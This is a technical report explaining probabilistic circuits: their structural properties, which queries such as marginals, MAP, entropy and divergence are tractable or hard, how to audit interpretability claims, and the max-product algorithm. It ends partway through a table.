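# Queries that stay intractable on tractable probabilistic circuits

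## Probabilistic circuits and what it means for a query to be hard

A probabilistic circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications that computes a joint probability distribution over a set of variables, such as a patient's symptoms. Given a value for every variable, it returns the probability of that combination. People build these circuits to get exact answers. In most expressive probabilistic models, the probability of a partial observation (fever and a rash, whatever the other symptoms) is a sum over exponentially many cases, so practitioners approximate it. A circuit with the right structure computes it exactly in one pass through the graph.

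These models are usually called "tractable", but the word covers fewer queries than it seems to. Even when a circuit handles partial observations easily, it can be very hard to find the most likely state of all the variables, the most likely values of a few of them, the entropy of the distribution, or its distance from another circuit's distribution. Most of these queries become easy if the circuit has some further structural property, but requiring that property has a drawback, often a much larger circuit.

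### Nodes, weights and a three-component example

A circuit has three kinds of node. An input node, or leaf, holds a simple distribution, typically over one variable. A product node multiplies the values of its children, and so represents independent parts. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, and so represents a mixture of alternatives. A node's scope is the set of variables that appear at or below it, and a circuit's size is the number of edges in its graph. Weights are never negative, and in the circuits discussed here the weights at each sum node add up to one. This restriction does not reduce the modelling power of a circuit with the two basic properties defined below (Peharz, 2026, *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*).

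A small circuit over two binary variables, X1 and X2, will serve for calculations throughout. Its root is a sum node with three children, A, B and C, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each child is a product of one leaf for X1 and one leaf for X2:

- A puts all its mass on X1 = 1, X2 = 0.
- B has X1 = 0 for certain, and X2 = 1 with probability 0.9.
- C has X1 = 0 for certain, and X2 = 1 with probability 0.8.

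The circuit therefore has six leaves, three products, one sum and nine edges. The values of the components at each state, and their weighted average at the root, are below.

| State (X1, X2) | A | B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One can also read the root as a hidden variable that selects component A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.3, or C with probability 0.3. The selected component then generates X1 and X2. Every sum node in a larger circuit represents such a choice, so a graph of modest size can represent a mixture with exponentially many components.

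### Why one pass gives any marginal

A marginal is the probability of an assignment to some of the variables, with the rest summed out. If a model has 50 unobserved binary variables, the direct sum has 2^50 terms, about 10^15. The circuit algorithm avoids the sum altogether:

1. At each leaf whose variable is observed, enter the probability of the observed value.
2. At each leaf whose variable is unobserved, enter 1, the total of its probabilities.
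3. Work upwards, multiplying at product nodes and averaging at sum nodes, and read the marginal off the root.

To compute P(X1 = 1) in the example, we set the three leaves for X2 to 1. The leaves for X1 are 1 in A and 0 in B and C, so the products are 1, 0 and 0, and the root is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4. For P(X2 = 1), we set the leaves for X1 to 1, and the leaves for X2 are 0, 0.9 and 0.8. The root is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.51. Both results match the table. Each pass uses every edge once, so the time grows linearly with the size of the circuit.

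The method works because summation can move down through the graph. At a sum node, the order of two additions makes no difference, so that the marginal of a mixture is the mixture of the marginals:

Σ_z Σ_i w_i N_i(y, z) = Σ_i w_i Σ_z N_i(y, z)

Here y stands for the observed values, z runs over the unobserved ones, and N_i is the i-th child with weight w_i. At a product node whose children N and M have no variable in common, the sum splits into two smaller sums:

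Σ_z Σ_z′ N(y, z) M(y′, z′) = (Σ_z N(y, z)) × (Σ_z′ M(y′, z′))

Repeating these two steps from the root down pushes all the summation into the leaves, where it is trivial. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums.

One of the two structural properties the argument needs is *decomposability*, which means that the children of each product node cover disjoint sets of variables. For example, a product node can have one child over {X1} and another over {X2, X3}, but not two children that both cover X1. If both children were leaves describing X1 as a fair coin, the product would be 0.25 at X1 = 0 and 0.25 at X1 = 1, for a total of 0.5, but the pass would multiply the leaves' totals, 1 and 1, and return 1.

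A circuit is *smooth* if all children of each sum node cover the same variables. For example, a sum node might have two children that each cover X1 and X2. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) gives a very small circuit that breaks this rule. In the notation used here, its first child has the value 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1, and its second child has the value 1 when X1 is 0, regardless of X2. Two states have X1 = 0, each with the value 1, so the correct total for X1 = 0 is 2, but the pass returns 1 because the second child has no factor for X2. Multiplying that child by a node that covers X2 and equals 1 at either value fixes the error. For discrete variables, this repair enlarges a circuit only polynomially.

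Smoothness and decomposability are also necessary for the pass to give correct marginals on a graph whatever its parameters, as Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) prove in *Probabilistic Circuits*. They add that a circuit without these properties may still have marginals that are easy to compute by another method. The pass also works on some of these circuits. *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) ties its correctness to the polynomial that the circuit computes rather than to the shape of the graph, as discussed below.

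Conditional probabilities are ratios of two marginals, so they follow directly. In the example, P(X2 = 0) is 0.49 and P(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) is 0.09, so the probability of X1 = 0 given X2 = 0 is 0.09 / 0.49, or about 0.18. Means and variances can be computed with the same kind of pass, using different numbers at the leaves.

### Properties that marginals do not need

Other queries depend on further properties, such as determinism. A circuit is *deterministic* if, for every complete assignment, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. For example, a sum node can act like a fork in a decision tree, with one child that is zero unless X1 = 1 and another that is zero unless X1 = 0. The three-component example is not deterministic, because B and C are both non-zero at the state (0, 1), where their values are 0.9 and 0.8, and also at (0, 0). Some papers, including *Approximation Complexity of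 Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017), call such circuits "selective".

*Q-determinism* is a stricter version of determinism, defined for a chosen set Q of variables. At every sum node that covers any variable in Q, the values of Q alone must leave at most one child non-zero. For example, a sum node over X1 and X2 might have one child for X2 = 0 and one for X2 = 1, with X1 free in both. This node is deterministic, and it is Q-deterministic for Q = {X2}. It is not Q-deterministic for Q = {X1}, because knowing X1 rules out neither child.

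Two more properties concern how product nodes divide their variables. Two circuits are *compatible* if their product nodes split the variables in the same way, which makes it possible to multiply the circuits efficiently. For example, two circuits that both separate X1 from {X2, X3} and then X2 from X3 are compatible, but in general neither is compatible with a circuit that first separates {X1, X2} from X3. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) also requires both circuits to be smooth and decomposable, and its definition allows some regrouping before the comparison. For instance, a product of three separate leaves can be treated as splitting X1 from {X2, X3} or {X1, X2} from X3. A circuit is *structured decomposable* if it is compatible with itself, meaning that all its product nodes over the same variables split them in the same way.

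The three-component example is smooth, decomposable and structured decomposable. Because it is a mixture of products of single-variable leaves, it is also compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over X1 and X2. It lacks only determinism, but without determinism the standard shortcut for finding its most likely state fails.

One can check smoothness, decomposability and the matching of splits by listing the variables under each node, but this is not enough to check determinism, which depends on which inputs make the functions under a node zero.

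### Origins, and the price of structure

The idea goes back to *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2003). A Bayesian network describes a distribution through a graph of dependencies and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Darwiche turned such a network into a polynomial. The conference version starts with a table of two true-or-false variables, a and b, whose four rows have the probabilities 0.03, 0.27, 0.56 and 0.14. Darwiche multiplies each row's probability by one switch for each value in the row, then adds the products. A switch is 1 if its value agrees with the evidence and 0 otherwise, so only the rows that agree with the evidence add to the sum. With a true and b unobserved, the polynomial equals 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30.

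This "network polynomial" has one term for every state, so the number of terms is exponential in the number of variables. An arithmetic circuit is a factored form of the polynomial and is sometimes far smaller. The polynomial's partial derivatives are also probabilities, so one pass up the circuit and one pass down give the marginal of every variable given the evidence.

Darwiche's circuits were smooth, decomposable and deterministic. Poon and Domingos (2011), in *Sum-Product Networks*, dropped determinism but could still compute marginals in linear time, and they learned their circuits from data instead of deriving them from an existing model. (They say "complete" for smooth, and they allow a slightly looser condition than decomposability.) Cutset networks, probabilistic sentential decision diagrams and several other formalisms were developed around the same time. Choi, Vergari and Van den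 Broeck then grouped all of these as "probabilistic circuits" and described each by its structural properties. In this report, "sum-product network" means a smooth and decomposable circuit that need not be deterministic.

Choi and Darwiche prove that some distributions have exponentially smaller circuits without determinism than with it. Requiring even the basic properties can make circuits large. Peharz notes that circuits can approximate any density, but some distributions with a compact graphical model need a circuit of exponential size. Tractability therefore doesn't guarantee a small circuit, and a linear-time guarantee is of little use if the circuit is too large to store.

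### Query classes and tractability

A query is a question about the distribution, and a query class is the set of all questions of one form. For example, "What is the probability of fever and a rash?" belongs to the class of marginals, as does the same question about any other symptoms. Three classes come up often in this report: marginals, MAP and marginal MAP. MAP means finding the most likely joint assignment of all variables that the evidence does not fix. Marginal MAP means finding the most likely assignment of a chosen subset, with the other unobserved variables summed out. In much of the Bayesian-network literature, what this report calls MAP is called MPE, for "most probable explanation", and "MAP" means marginal MAP.

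Choi and colleagues call a query class tractable on a family of models if an algorithm can answer every query in the class exactly, on every model in the family, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Polynomial means bounded by some fixed power of the size, such as its square. Because tractability depends on the query class as well as the models, the phrase "a tractable model" is incomplete unless the query class is named.

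A model that is easy for one query may be hard for another that looks no more demanding. In a Bayesian network, the probability of a complete state is easy to compute because it takes one multiplication per variable, but marginals are hard, and by the usual measures harder than MAP. The order of these last two reverses on sum-product networks, where marginals take linear time and MAP is NP-hard.

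### The kinds of hard question

Complexity theory sorts problems by the form of the question. The formula "x1 and (x2 or x3)", where each variable is true or false, is enough to illustrate the classes that matter here. Three of its eight possible assignments make it true.

| Class | Form of the question | Put to the formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Does some candidate pass an easy test? | Does any assignment make it true? | Yes |
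| coNP | Do all candidates pass? | Do all assignments make it true? | No |
| #P | How many candidates pass? | How many assignments make it true? | 3 |
| PP | Do more than half pass? | Do more than four of the eight? | No |
| NP^PP | Is there a partial choice after which more than half pass? | Can one fix x1 so that most settings of x2 and x3 work? | Yes: with x1 true, 3 of 4 |

With three variables all of this is trivial. With 300 there are 2^300 assignments, and no known method avoids exponential time on every formula.

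For a problem in NP, every "yes" has a witness that can be checked quickly, here a single assignment, but a "no" may have no short proof. In coNP this is reversed, and one counterexample is enough to prove a "no". With a probabilistic circuit, we can prove that some state has a probability of at least 0.5 by giving the state and evaluating the circuit once, but there may be no short proof that no state reaches 0.6.

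Counting problems (#P) and their yes-or-no counterparts (PP) are thought to be harder still, because finding one witness does not show that a majority of candidates are witnesses. Random sampling may not reveal a majority either, since the margin above one half can be exponentially small (*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, 2022). NP^PP combines search with counting. It contains the problems that would be in NP if algorithms could use a PP oracle, denoted by the superscript, which is an imaginary subroutine that answers any PP question in one step.

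A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, classify the yes-or-no forms ("is there a state with probability above p?") of the three main queries on Bayesian networks. MAP is complete for NP, marginals for PP and marginal MAP for NP^PP.

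### Reductions and approximation factors

Proofs that a problem is hard nearly always use a reduction, a fast translation of every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the known hard problem.

Park and Darwiche's translation of formulas into Bayesian networks is a good example. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose probability table is that operator's truth table. The probability that the topmost operator is true is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of coins. For the formula above, it is 3/8. Anyone who could compute marginals quickly on every Bayesian network could therefore count satisfying assignments quickly.

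Because a smooth and decomposable circuit gives marginals in linear time, the same reduction implies that no fast procedure can convert every Bayesian network into such a circuit unless counting is easy. For some networks, then, whoever builds the circuit must compute for a long time, accept a large circuit, or represent a different distribution.

When an exact answer is intractable, an approximate one may be acceptable. For maximisation, Conaty and colleagues measure the loss by an approximation factor. An algorithm has factor f if the best probability is never more than f times the probability of the state it returns. In the three-component example, the best state has probability 0.51, so an algorithm that returned (1, 0), with probability 0.40, would be within a factor of 0.51 / 0.40, or about 1.28. The factor may grow with the size of the circuit. The guarantee's usefulness then depends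 on how fast the factor grows, because a factor of 2 narrows the answer considerably while a factor of 2^100 rules out almost nothing.

Approximation can itself be NP-hard. In Park and Darwiche's construction, the probability is zero exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. An estimate within a fixed factor of the true probability is zero exactly when that probability is zero, so even a very loose multiplicative approximation would be enough to decide whether the formula has a solution. The argument does not cover additive error, because an error of up to 0.01 is too large to distinguish zero from one in a billion.

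### What worst-case hardness means for one circuit

If a query is NP-hard on sum-product networks, then no algorithm answers it correctly and in polynomial time on every such network, under the standard assumption that P (the problems with polynomial-time algorithms) differs from NP. This result describes how running time grows with network size across an infinite family, and it implies nothing about any particular network. For example, the three-component network belongs to a family on which MAP is NP-hard, but four evaluations are enough to find its most likely state.

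Larger circuits can be easy too. A computer can evaluate a moderately sized circuit at all of the roughly one million states of 20 unobserved binary variables. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 states, which is too many to enumerate, but special structure may still help. Park and Darwiche observe that the standard exact algorithms for Bayesian networks take time exponential only in a measure of how far the network is from being a tree, and that many networks can be solved in practice even though the general problem is very difficult.

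Hard instances also tend to be artificial, since the proofs build them by encoding other hard problems. Conaty and colleagues tested an improved approximation method for MAP on circuits that encode a hard graph problem and on circuits learned from real data. The method often clearly beat the usual heuristic, but by less on the learned circuits. This is consistent with learned circuits being easier than the worst case, but the evidence is indirect, because a small gap between two approximate methods does not show that either is close to the optimum.

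A hardness theorem applies to a whole class of circuits, so a developer's claim to have found the most likely state of one particular circuit may well be true. The developer may have enumerated the states or exploited some structure, and should be able to explain which. But if P differs from NP, a tool that is claimed to find the most likely state of any sum-product network, exactly and fast, is sometimes wrong, sometimes slow, or in fact restricted to circuits with some extra property such as determinism.

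## Turning a claim of inspectability into queries that can be checked

Researchers who develop probabilistic circuits describe them as exact, efficient and reliable, and sometimes as interpretable. An auditor can test each claim by translating it into named queries and checking whether the circuit has the properties those queries need.

### What recent papers claim

Peharz writes that circuits represent a full joint distribution, as Bayesian networks do, but perform exact inference with about as much computation as running a neural network. A neural classifier that predicts a diagnosis from symptoms has learned only that task, while a circuit over the same variables can also predict one symptom from the others when the diagnosis is unknown. Peharz lists marginals, conditional probabilities, expectations and the most probable explanation (MAP) among the queries that structural constraints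 make tractable. However, MAP is tractable only for deterministic circuits.

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises exact marginals and conditional probabilities. Choi and colleagues add that one can certify in advance how much computation inference will take if the circuit has the right structure. These claims are easy to check because smoothness and decomposability are visible in the graph.

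In *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026) also call the behaviour of deterministic sum nodes interpretable, because each input activates at most one child. In the circuits they propose, each child covers one region of the input space, and they suggest that a developer could edit one region without retraining the whole model. Their experiments measure how well the circuits fit data, not whether people understand them, so the claim of interpretability rests on the model's structure.

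### Three meanings of "inspectable"

"Inspectable" can mean that a person can read the model and understand it. A person can do this with the three-component example, which has nine edges, but Choi and colleagues describe circuits with millions of connections. Even a four-variable circuit in their paper contains 32 distinct sub-circuits, one for each way of choosing a child at every sum node. The choices may also mean nothing to a reader. Component B in the example could correspond to a disease, or it could be an arbitrary cluster that improved the fit. Ordinary training does not ensure that these hidden choices are meaningful, but Sidheekh and Natarajan describe training methods that use a stronger "teacher" model to make them so.

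Inspectability can also mean that some queries have exact answers, which can be true even of a circuit that nobody can read. These answers are exact only for the circuit's own distribution. If the circuit fits its data badly, the exact probability it gives for having both a fever and a rash may be far from how often real patients have both.

Zhao and colleagues show that fit can be a problem. They compared small Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, with hidden Markov models, sequence models that can be written as probabilistic circuits. A hidden Markov model predicts the next word by averaging a fixed set of word distributions, and such averages are poorly suited to the sharp predictions that language often requires. When the researchers replaced this output step with the kind that Transformers use, the model performed about as well as a two-layer Transformer on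 the smaller of two text collections, but not on the larger. However, the modified model no longer consists only of sums and products, so the one-pass method for marginals does not apply to it.

In the strongest sense, a distribution is "inspectable" if any question about it can be answered efficiently. The hardness results rule this out for sum-product networks, unless P equals NP. Extending a circuit can also remove the basic guarantees, and Sidheekh and Natarajan warn that new operations can "silently break tractability". Their own starting point, for example, uses sum nodes that send each input to the child whose reference point is nearest. If the reference points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the boundary between the two regions is the slanted line x1 + x2 = 1. Whether a value of x1 falls in a region then depends on x2, so the integral no longer splits at product nodes, and computing it exactly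 is #P-hard in general. Marginals are therefore no longer easy to compute, even though these sum nodes are deterministic (except on the boundaries, which have zero probability).

Sidheekh and Natarajan restore exact inference by restricting the regions so that membership can be decided separately for each group of variables that the circuit splits apart. Alternatively, they keep the slanted regions and compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds.

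### Measuring interpretability by the difficulty of explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a formal way to compare classes of models by how hard it is to compute the answer to a query, meaning a question that an explanation should answer. A class of models C1 is strictly more "c-interpretable" than a class C2 with respect to a query Q if Q on C1 is in a complexity class K1, Q on C2 is hard for a class K2, and K1 is strictly contained in K2. For example, C1 is more c-interpretable if the query takes polynomial time on C1 and is NP-hard on C2, assuming P differs from NP.

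They apply this definition to classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Suppose that a journal uses such a classifier to accept or reject papers. They study four queries:

- **Minimum change:** could the author reverse the decision by changing at most k features of the paper?
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** do certain features, such as excessive length and small type, guarantee rejection whatever the other features are?
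- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- **Counting completions:** if some features are fixed, how many of the possible papers would the journal accept?

The paper covers three classes of models. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and it tests each variable at most once on any path. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network with one or more hidden layers.

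| Query | Free decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if algorithms could use an NP oracle.)

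On a perceptron, the first three queries are easy because one can rank the features by their influence on the decision. For example, flipping the most influential features first finds a minimum change. Counting is hard because it can encode the problem of counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack. On a decision diagram, a single bottom-up pass does the counting, much like the pass that computes marginals in a probabilistic circuit.

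Every query is at least as hard on neural networks as on perceptrons or decision diagrams. Neither of those two classes is easier on every query, because minimum sufficient reasons are easier to find on perceptrons and counting is easier on decision diagrams. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even on decision trees, which people often cite as the standard example of a readable model.

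Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. It describes the worst case, it depends on the chosen queries, and their study covers only explanations of single decisions. The measure also doesn't account for the reader, so it gives the same rating to a tree with ten branches and one with a million.

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature, and finds that the difficulty of a query can depend on whether the inputs are discrete or continuous. For instance, deciding whether a feature is redundant is strictly easier with continuous inputs. The paper finds no such gaps for decision trees, tree ensembles or neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a "context indicator" to restrict queries to inputs from the relevant distribution. Without this restriction, the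 smallest change that reverses a decision may produce an input that never occurs in practice.

The same definition applies to probabilistic circuits. MAP takes linear time on smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuits but is NP-hard on sum-product networks in general, so the deterministic circuits are strictly more c-interpretable with respect to MAP. Neither class has an advantage with respect to marginals. Under this definition, a claim of interpretability must therefore specify a query, just as a claim of tractability must.

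### Comparable results for neural networks

Some researchers try to explain a neural network by finding a small group of neurons that produces a particular behaviour. They call this "circuit discovery", but these circuits are unrelated to probabilistic circuits, so calling them "subnetworks" avoids confusion.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse this search on multilayer perceptrons. Given a network, an input and a number u, the basic problem is to find a subnetwork of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the full network on that input. This is NP-complete. If the subnetwork must match the full network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problems remain hard for shallow networks, and the optimisation versions are hard to approximate in all five senses they consider.

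Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between one input and all inputs partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a subnetwork reproduces a behaviour in tests but fails elsewhere.

Some weaker questions can be answered efficiently, such as finding a subnetwork that preserves the output on one input, together with a single neuron whose removal would change that output. A simple method is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining subnetwork may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues note that a well-known automated method (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) also removes one component at a time. They argue that it is well suited to this weaker problem but unlikely to solve the harder one of finding a subnetwork with no unnecessary neurons.

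These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Probabilistic circuits have an advantage over multilayer perceptrons in counting and marginals. Counting completions is #P-complete on multilayer perceptrons, and Barceló and colleagues show that even an efficient randomised approximation is unlikely to exist. A smooth and decomposable circuit gives the corresponding probability exactly in one pass. However, Adolfi and colleagues ask which internal parts produce an output, whereas a marginal concerns only the distribution. Finding the smallest part of a probabilistic circuit that accounts for an answer may therefore be hard even when marginals are easy.

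### From an audit question to a query

An auditor can translate a question into a query in four steps:

1. Write the question in ordinary words, and mark each variable as known, asked about or unknown.
2. Name the query class.
3. List the structural properties that make this class tractable.
4. Check whether the circuit has them.

A small change in a question's wording can change its query class. Choi and colleagues use a model of Los Angeles traffic to illustrate this. Suppose its variables are the day, the time and whether each road is jammed. If someone asks which combination of roads is most likely to be jammed on Monday at 9:30, the day and time are known and every other variable is asked about, so the query is MAP. If they ask the same question about Monday in general, the time is unknown and has to be summed out. The query is then marginal MAP, and determinism is no longer enough to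 make it tractable.

The table below applies these steps to six kinds of audit question about a medical model, assuming that every circuit is smooth and decomposable.

| Kind of question | Example | Query | Further property needed | Without that property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | How likely is a rash, given fever? | Ratio of two marginals | None | Not applicable |
| Most likely state | Given fever, what is the most likely combination of all other variables? | MAP | Determinism | NP-hard |
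| Most likely values of a subset | Given fever, which combination of diseases is most likely, with the other symptoms unknown? | Marginal MAP | Q-determinism for the diseases | NP-hard, even on deterministic circuits |
| Entropy | How uncertain is the model about all the variables together? | Shannon entropy | Determinism | Hard |
| Change since the last audit | How far has the distribution moved? | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new circuits | Both circuits deterministic, and compatible with each other | Hard |
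| Worst case under a condition | Which dangerous combination is most likely among those that satisfy the hospital's discharge rule? | MAP over the states that satisfy a logical condition | Deterministic, compatible circuits for the model and the condition | NP-hard |

KL divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of that distribution's probability to the other's. Vergari and colleagues worked out which properties make entropy and divergences like this one tractable. But Ciotinga and Choi (2024) prove in *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* that one version of the Wasserstein distance is coNP-hard to compute, even on deterministic and structured decomposable circuits. For some classes of circuit, even deciding whether two circuits represent the same distribution is hard, according to *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (2021).

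The last row applies to conditions such as "at least two danger signs are present", which need their own circuit. A condition that only fixes some variables, such as the patient's sex, is ordinary evidence, so the second row applies.

An auditor may also use "worst case" to mean the combination of drugs that makes a bad reaction most probable. Finding it means maximising the conditional probability of a reaction given the drugs, whereas marginal MAP with the reaction as evidence maximises the joint probability of the drugs and the reaction. The two can give different answers, because a rarely prescribed combination may be very dangerous and still account for few reactions.

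### Questions about a few variables

Answering a question about only a few variables requires none of the further properties in the table, because the answer depends only on the joint distribution of those variables. For k binary variables, this distribution is a list of 2^k marginals, each computed in one pass through the circuit. With this list, one can find the most likely combination of values, compute the variables' entropy, compare two versions of the model on them, or search for the worst case under a condition.

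The cost depends on k and on the size of the circuit, however many other variables the model has. Suppose that a circuit has a million edges and a computer processes a billion edges per second:

| k | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | About 1 trillion | 35 years |

Faster hardware changes these figures, but each extra binary variable still doubles the work. Variables with more values increase the work faster, so ten four-valued variables need as many passes as 20 binary ones.

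Hardness becomes a practical problem when a question involves many variables at once, and checking small groups of them is not always a good substitute. Suppose the old version of a model represents 21 independent fair coins, and the new version represents the same coins but allows only outcomes with an even number of heads. Any 20 of the coins have the same distribution in both versions, so an auditor who compared every group of 20 would find no change, even though half of the outcomes have become impossible.

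### Why determinism is hard to check

Five of the six rows in the table of audit questions require some form of determinism. To prove that a circuit lacks it, an auditor needs only one state at which two children of the same sum node are non-zero. In the three-component example, components B and C are both non-zero whenever X1 = 0, which has probability 0.6. If an auditor draws ten random states from this circuit, the chance that none reveals the overlap is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000.

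The check is even simpler in the many learned circuits whose leaves all give every value positive probability, or positive density in the case of Gaussian leaves. Every child of every sum node is then non-zero on every input, so any sum node with at least two children and positive weights violates determinism.

Proving that a circuit is deterministic can be much harder, because the auditor must rule out an overlap at every state, and random sampling is likely to miss a very rare one. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) gives a short proof of hardness for Boolean circuits, which compute true or false with logical gates. The proof joins an arbitrary Boolean circuit C to the constant true with an "or" gate. This gate is deterministic exactly when C is never true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. But if C is decomposable, it can be decided in linear time,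 so this proof doesn't show that checking determinism is hard for decomposable circuits.

It is still coNP-hard, and the proof uses ordered binary decision diagrams. Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *A Circus of Circuits*, define these as diagrams in which each node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for each value, and all paths test the variables in a consistent order. Each path ends at "true" or "false". The proof has four steps:

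1. Take two such diagrams over the same variables, with different variable orders. Each should have at least one satisfying assignment, which is easy to check.
2. Turn each diagram into a probabilistic circuit that is non-zero exactly on its satisfying assignments. Each test becomes a sum node with one child for each value of the tested variable. The resulting circuit is deterministic and decomposable, and one can make it smooth cheaply.
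3. Join the two circuits under a new sum node with weights of 0.5 each.
4. All the other sum nodes are deterministic, so the whole circuit is deterministic exactly when no assignment satisfies both diagrams.

Deciding whether some assignment satisfies both diagrams is NP-hard, a result that Ciotinga and Choi take from a 1998 book by Meinel and Theobald. A fast test for determinism would solve this problem, with "yes" and "no" swapped, so checking determinism is coNP-hard.

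The proof depends on the two diagrams testing the variables in different orders. If the orders are the same, an algorithm can follow both diagrams side by side and record which pairs of nodes are reachable together. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two sizes, so the check is fast. If the orders differ, the second diagram may begin with a variable that the first tests last, and this method fails. The worst-case question in the table of audit questions is hard for the same reason. If one diagram represents the model and the other represents the condition, even deciding whether any possible state meets the condition can be NP-hard.

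### Which circuits are deterministic by construction

Developers avoid this problem by building circuits that are guaranteed to be deterministic. They usually use decision nodes, which are sum nodes whose children require different values of the same variable, like the forks in a decision tree. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) notes that this property implies determinism, and developers can check for the property by inspecting the graph. *Lower Bounds for Exact Model Counting and Applications in Probabilistic Databases* (2013) reports that nearly all methods that use deterministic, decomposable logical circuits rely on decision nodes.

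Several families of probabilistic circuit have a guarantee of this kind:

- **Cutset networks** test one variable at a time and then use simple tree-shaped models for the remaining variables.
- **Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams** choose between logical conditions that cannot hold together. They are also structured decomposable.
- **Circuits compiled from Bayesian networks** by Darwiche's method are deterministic as well.
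- **The region-based circuits of Sidheekh and Natarajan** assign each input to one region at each sum node that uses this mechanism. They have exact marginals only if the regions match the way the circuit splits its variables.

Most large circuits learned from data are not guaranteed to be deterministic. Sum-product networks usually mix overlapping components. Hidden Markov models, which Zhao and colleagues use as representative circuits for language, are generally not deterministic because two hidden states can produce the same word. Most "tensorized" circuits also lack the guarantee. They arrange their nodes in large arrays so that graphics processors can train millions of parameters, which Sidheekh and Natarajan describe as one of the main ways to scale circuits up. An auditor can expect exact marginals and conditional probabilities from all these models, but a claim of exact MAP, entropy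 or KL divergence would need further justification.

Later changes can also remove determinism. If a decision node tests a variable for the type of disease and the developer sums that variable out, the node becomes an ordinary mixture whose components may overlap. Other changes preserve determinism, as *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) proves for its algorithm that changes how a circuit splits its variables. The auditor therefore needs to know how the developer built and later changed the circuit, and should run the checks on the version in use.

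## Finding the single most likely state

On a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit, one pass finds the most likely state. It works like the pass for marginals but takes a maximum wherever that pass adds. Without determinism, the same pass still returns a state, but it may not be the most likely one. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonably close answer on every circuit that is smooth and decomposable but not deterministic.

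### How a maximum moves through a circuit

Peharz derives the one-pass method for MAP by moving the maximum over states down from the root, much as the derivation for marginals moves a sum.

At a product node whose children N and M have no variable in common, the maximum splits in two:

max_{y,z} N(y) M(z) = (max_y N(y)) × (max_z M(z))

Neither factor is negative, so raising one never lowers the product. The children share no variables, so each can be maximized separately. If both children covered X1, the best value of X1 for one might be the worst for the other.

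At a deterministic sum node, at most one term is non-zero at any state, so the sum equals its largest term. The order of two maxima makes no difference, which gives:

max_x Σ_i w_i N_i(x) = max_x max_i w_i N_i(x) = max_i w_i max_x N_i(x)

The node's best state is therefore the best state of one of its children. Repeating these steps down to the leaves gives the algorithm known as max-product:

1. At each leaf, enter the probability of the most likely value that agrees with the evidence.
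2. Work upwards, multiplying at product nodes. At each sum node, multiply each child's value by its weight and keep the largest result.
3. Go back down from the root, following the kept child at each sum node and every child at each product node. The values chosen at the leaves form the answer.

Like the pass for marginals, this takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

### What goes wrong when components overlap

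If two children of a sum node are non-zero at the same state, the sum can exceed its largest term. The chain of equalities then becomes a pair of inequalities:

max_i w_i max_x N_i(x) ≤ max_x Σ_i w_i N_i(x) ≤ Σ_i w_i max_x N_i(x)

Max-product computes the left-hand side. The true maximum may be larger, because several children can each contribute a moderate amount to the same state. The true maximum can also be smaller than the right-hand side, because the children may peak at different states.

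The three-component example shows the error. Each component has an obvious best state:

| Component | Best state | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|
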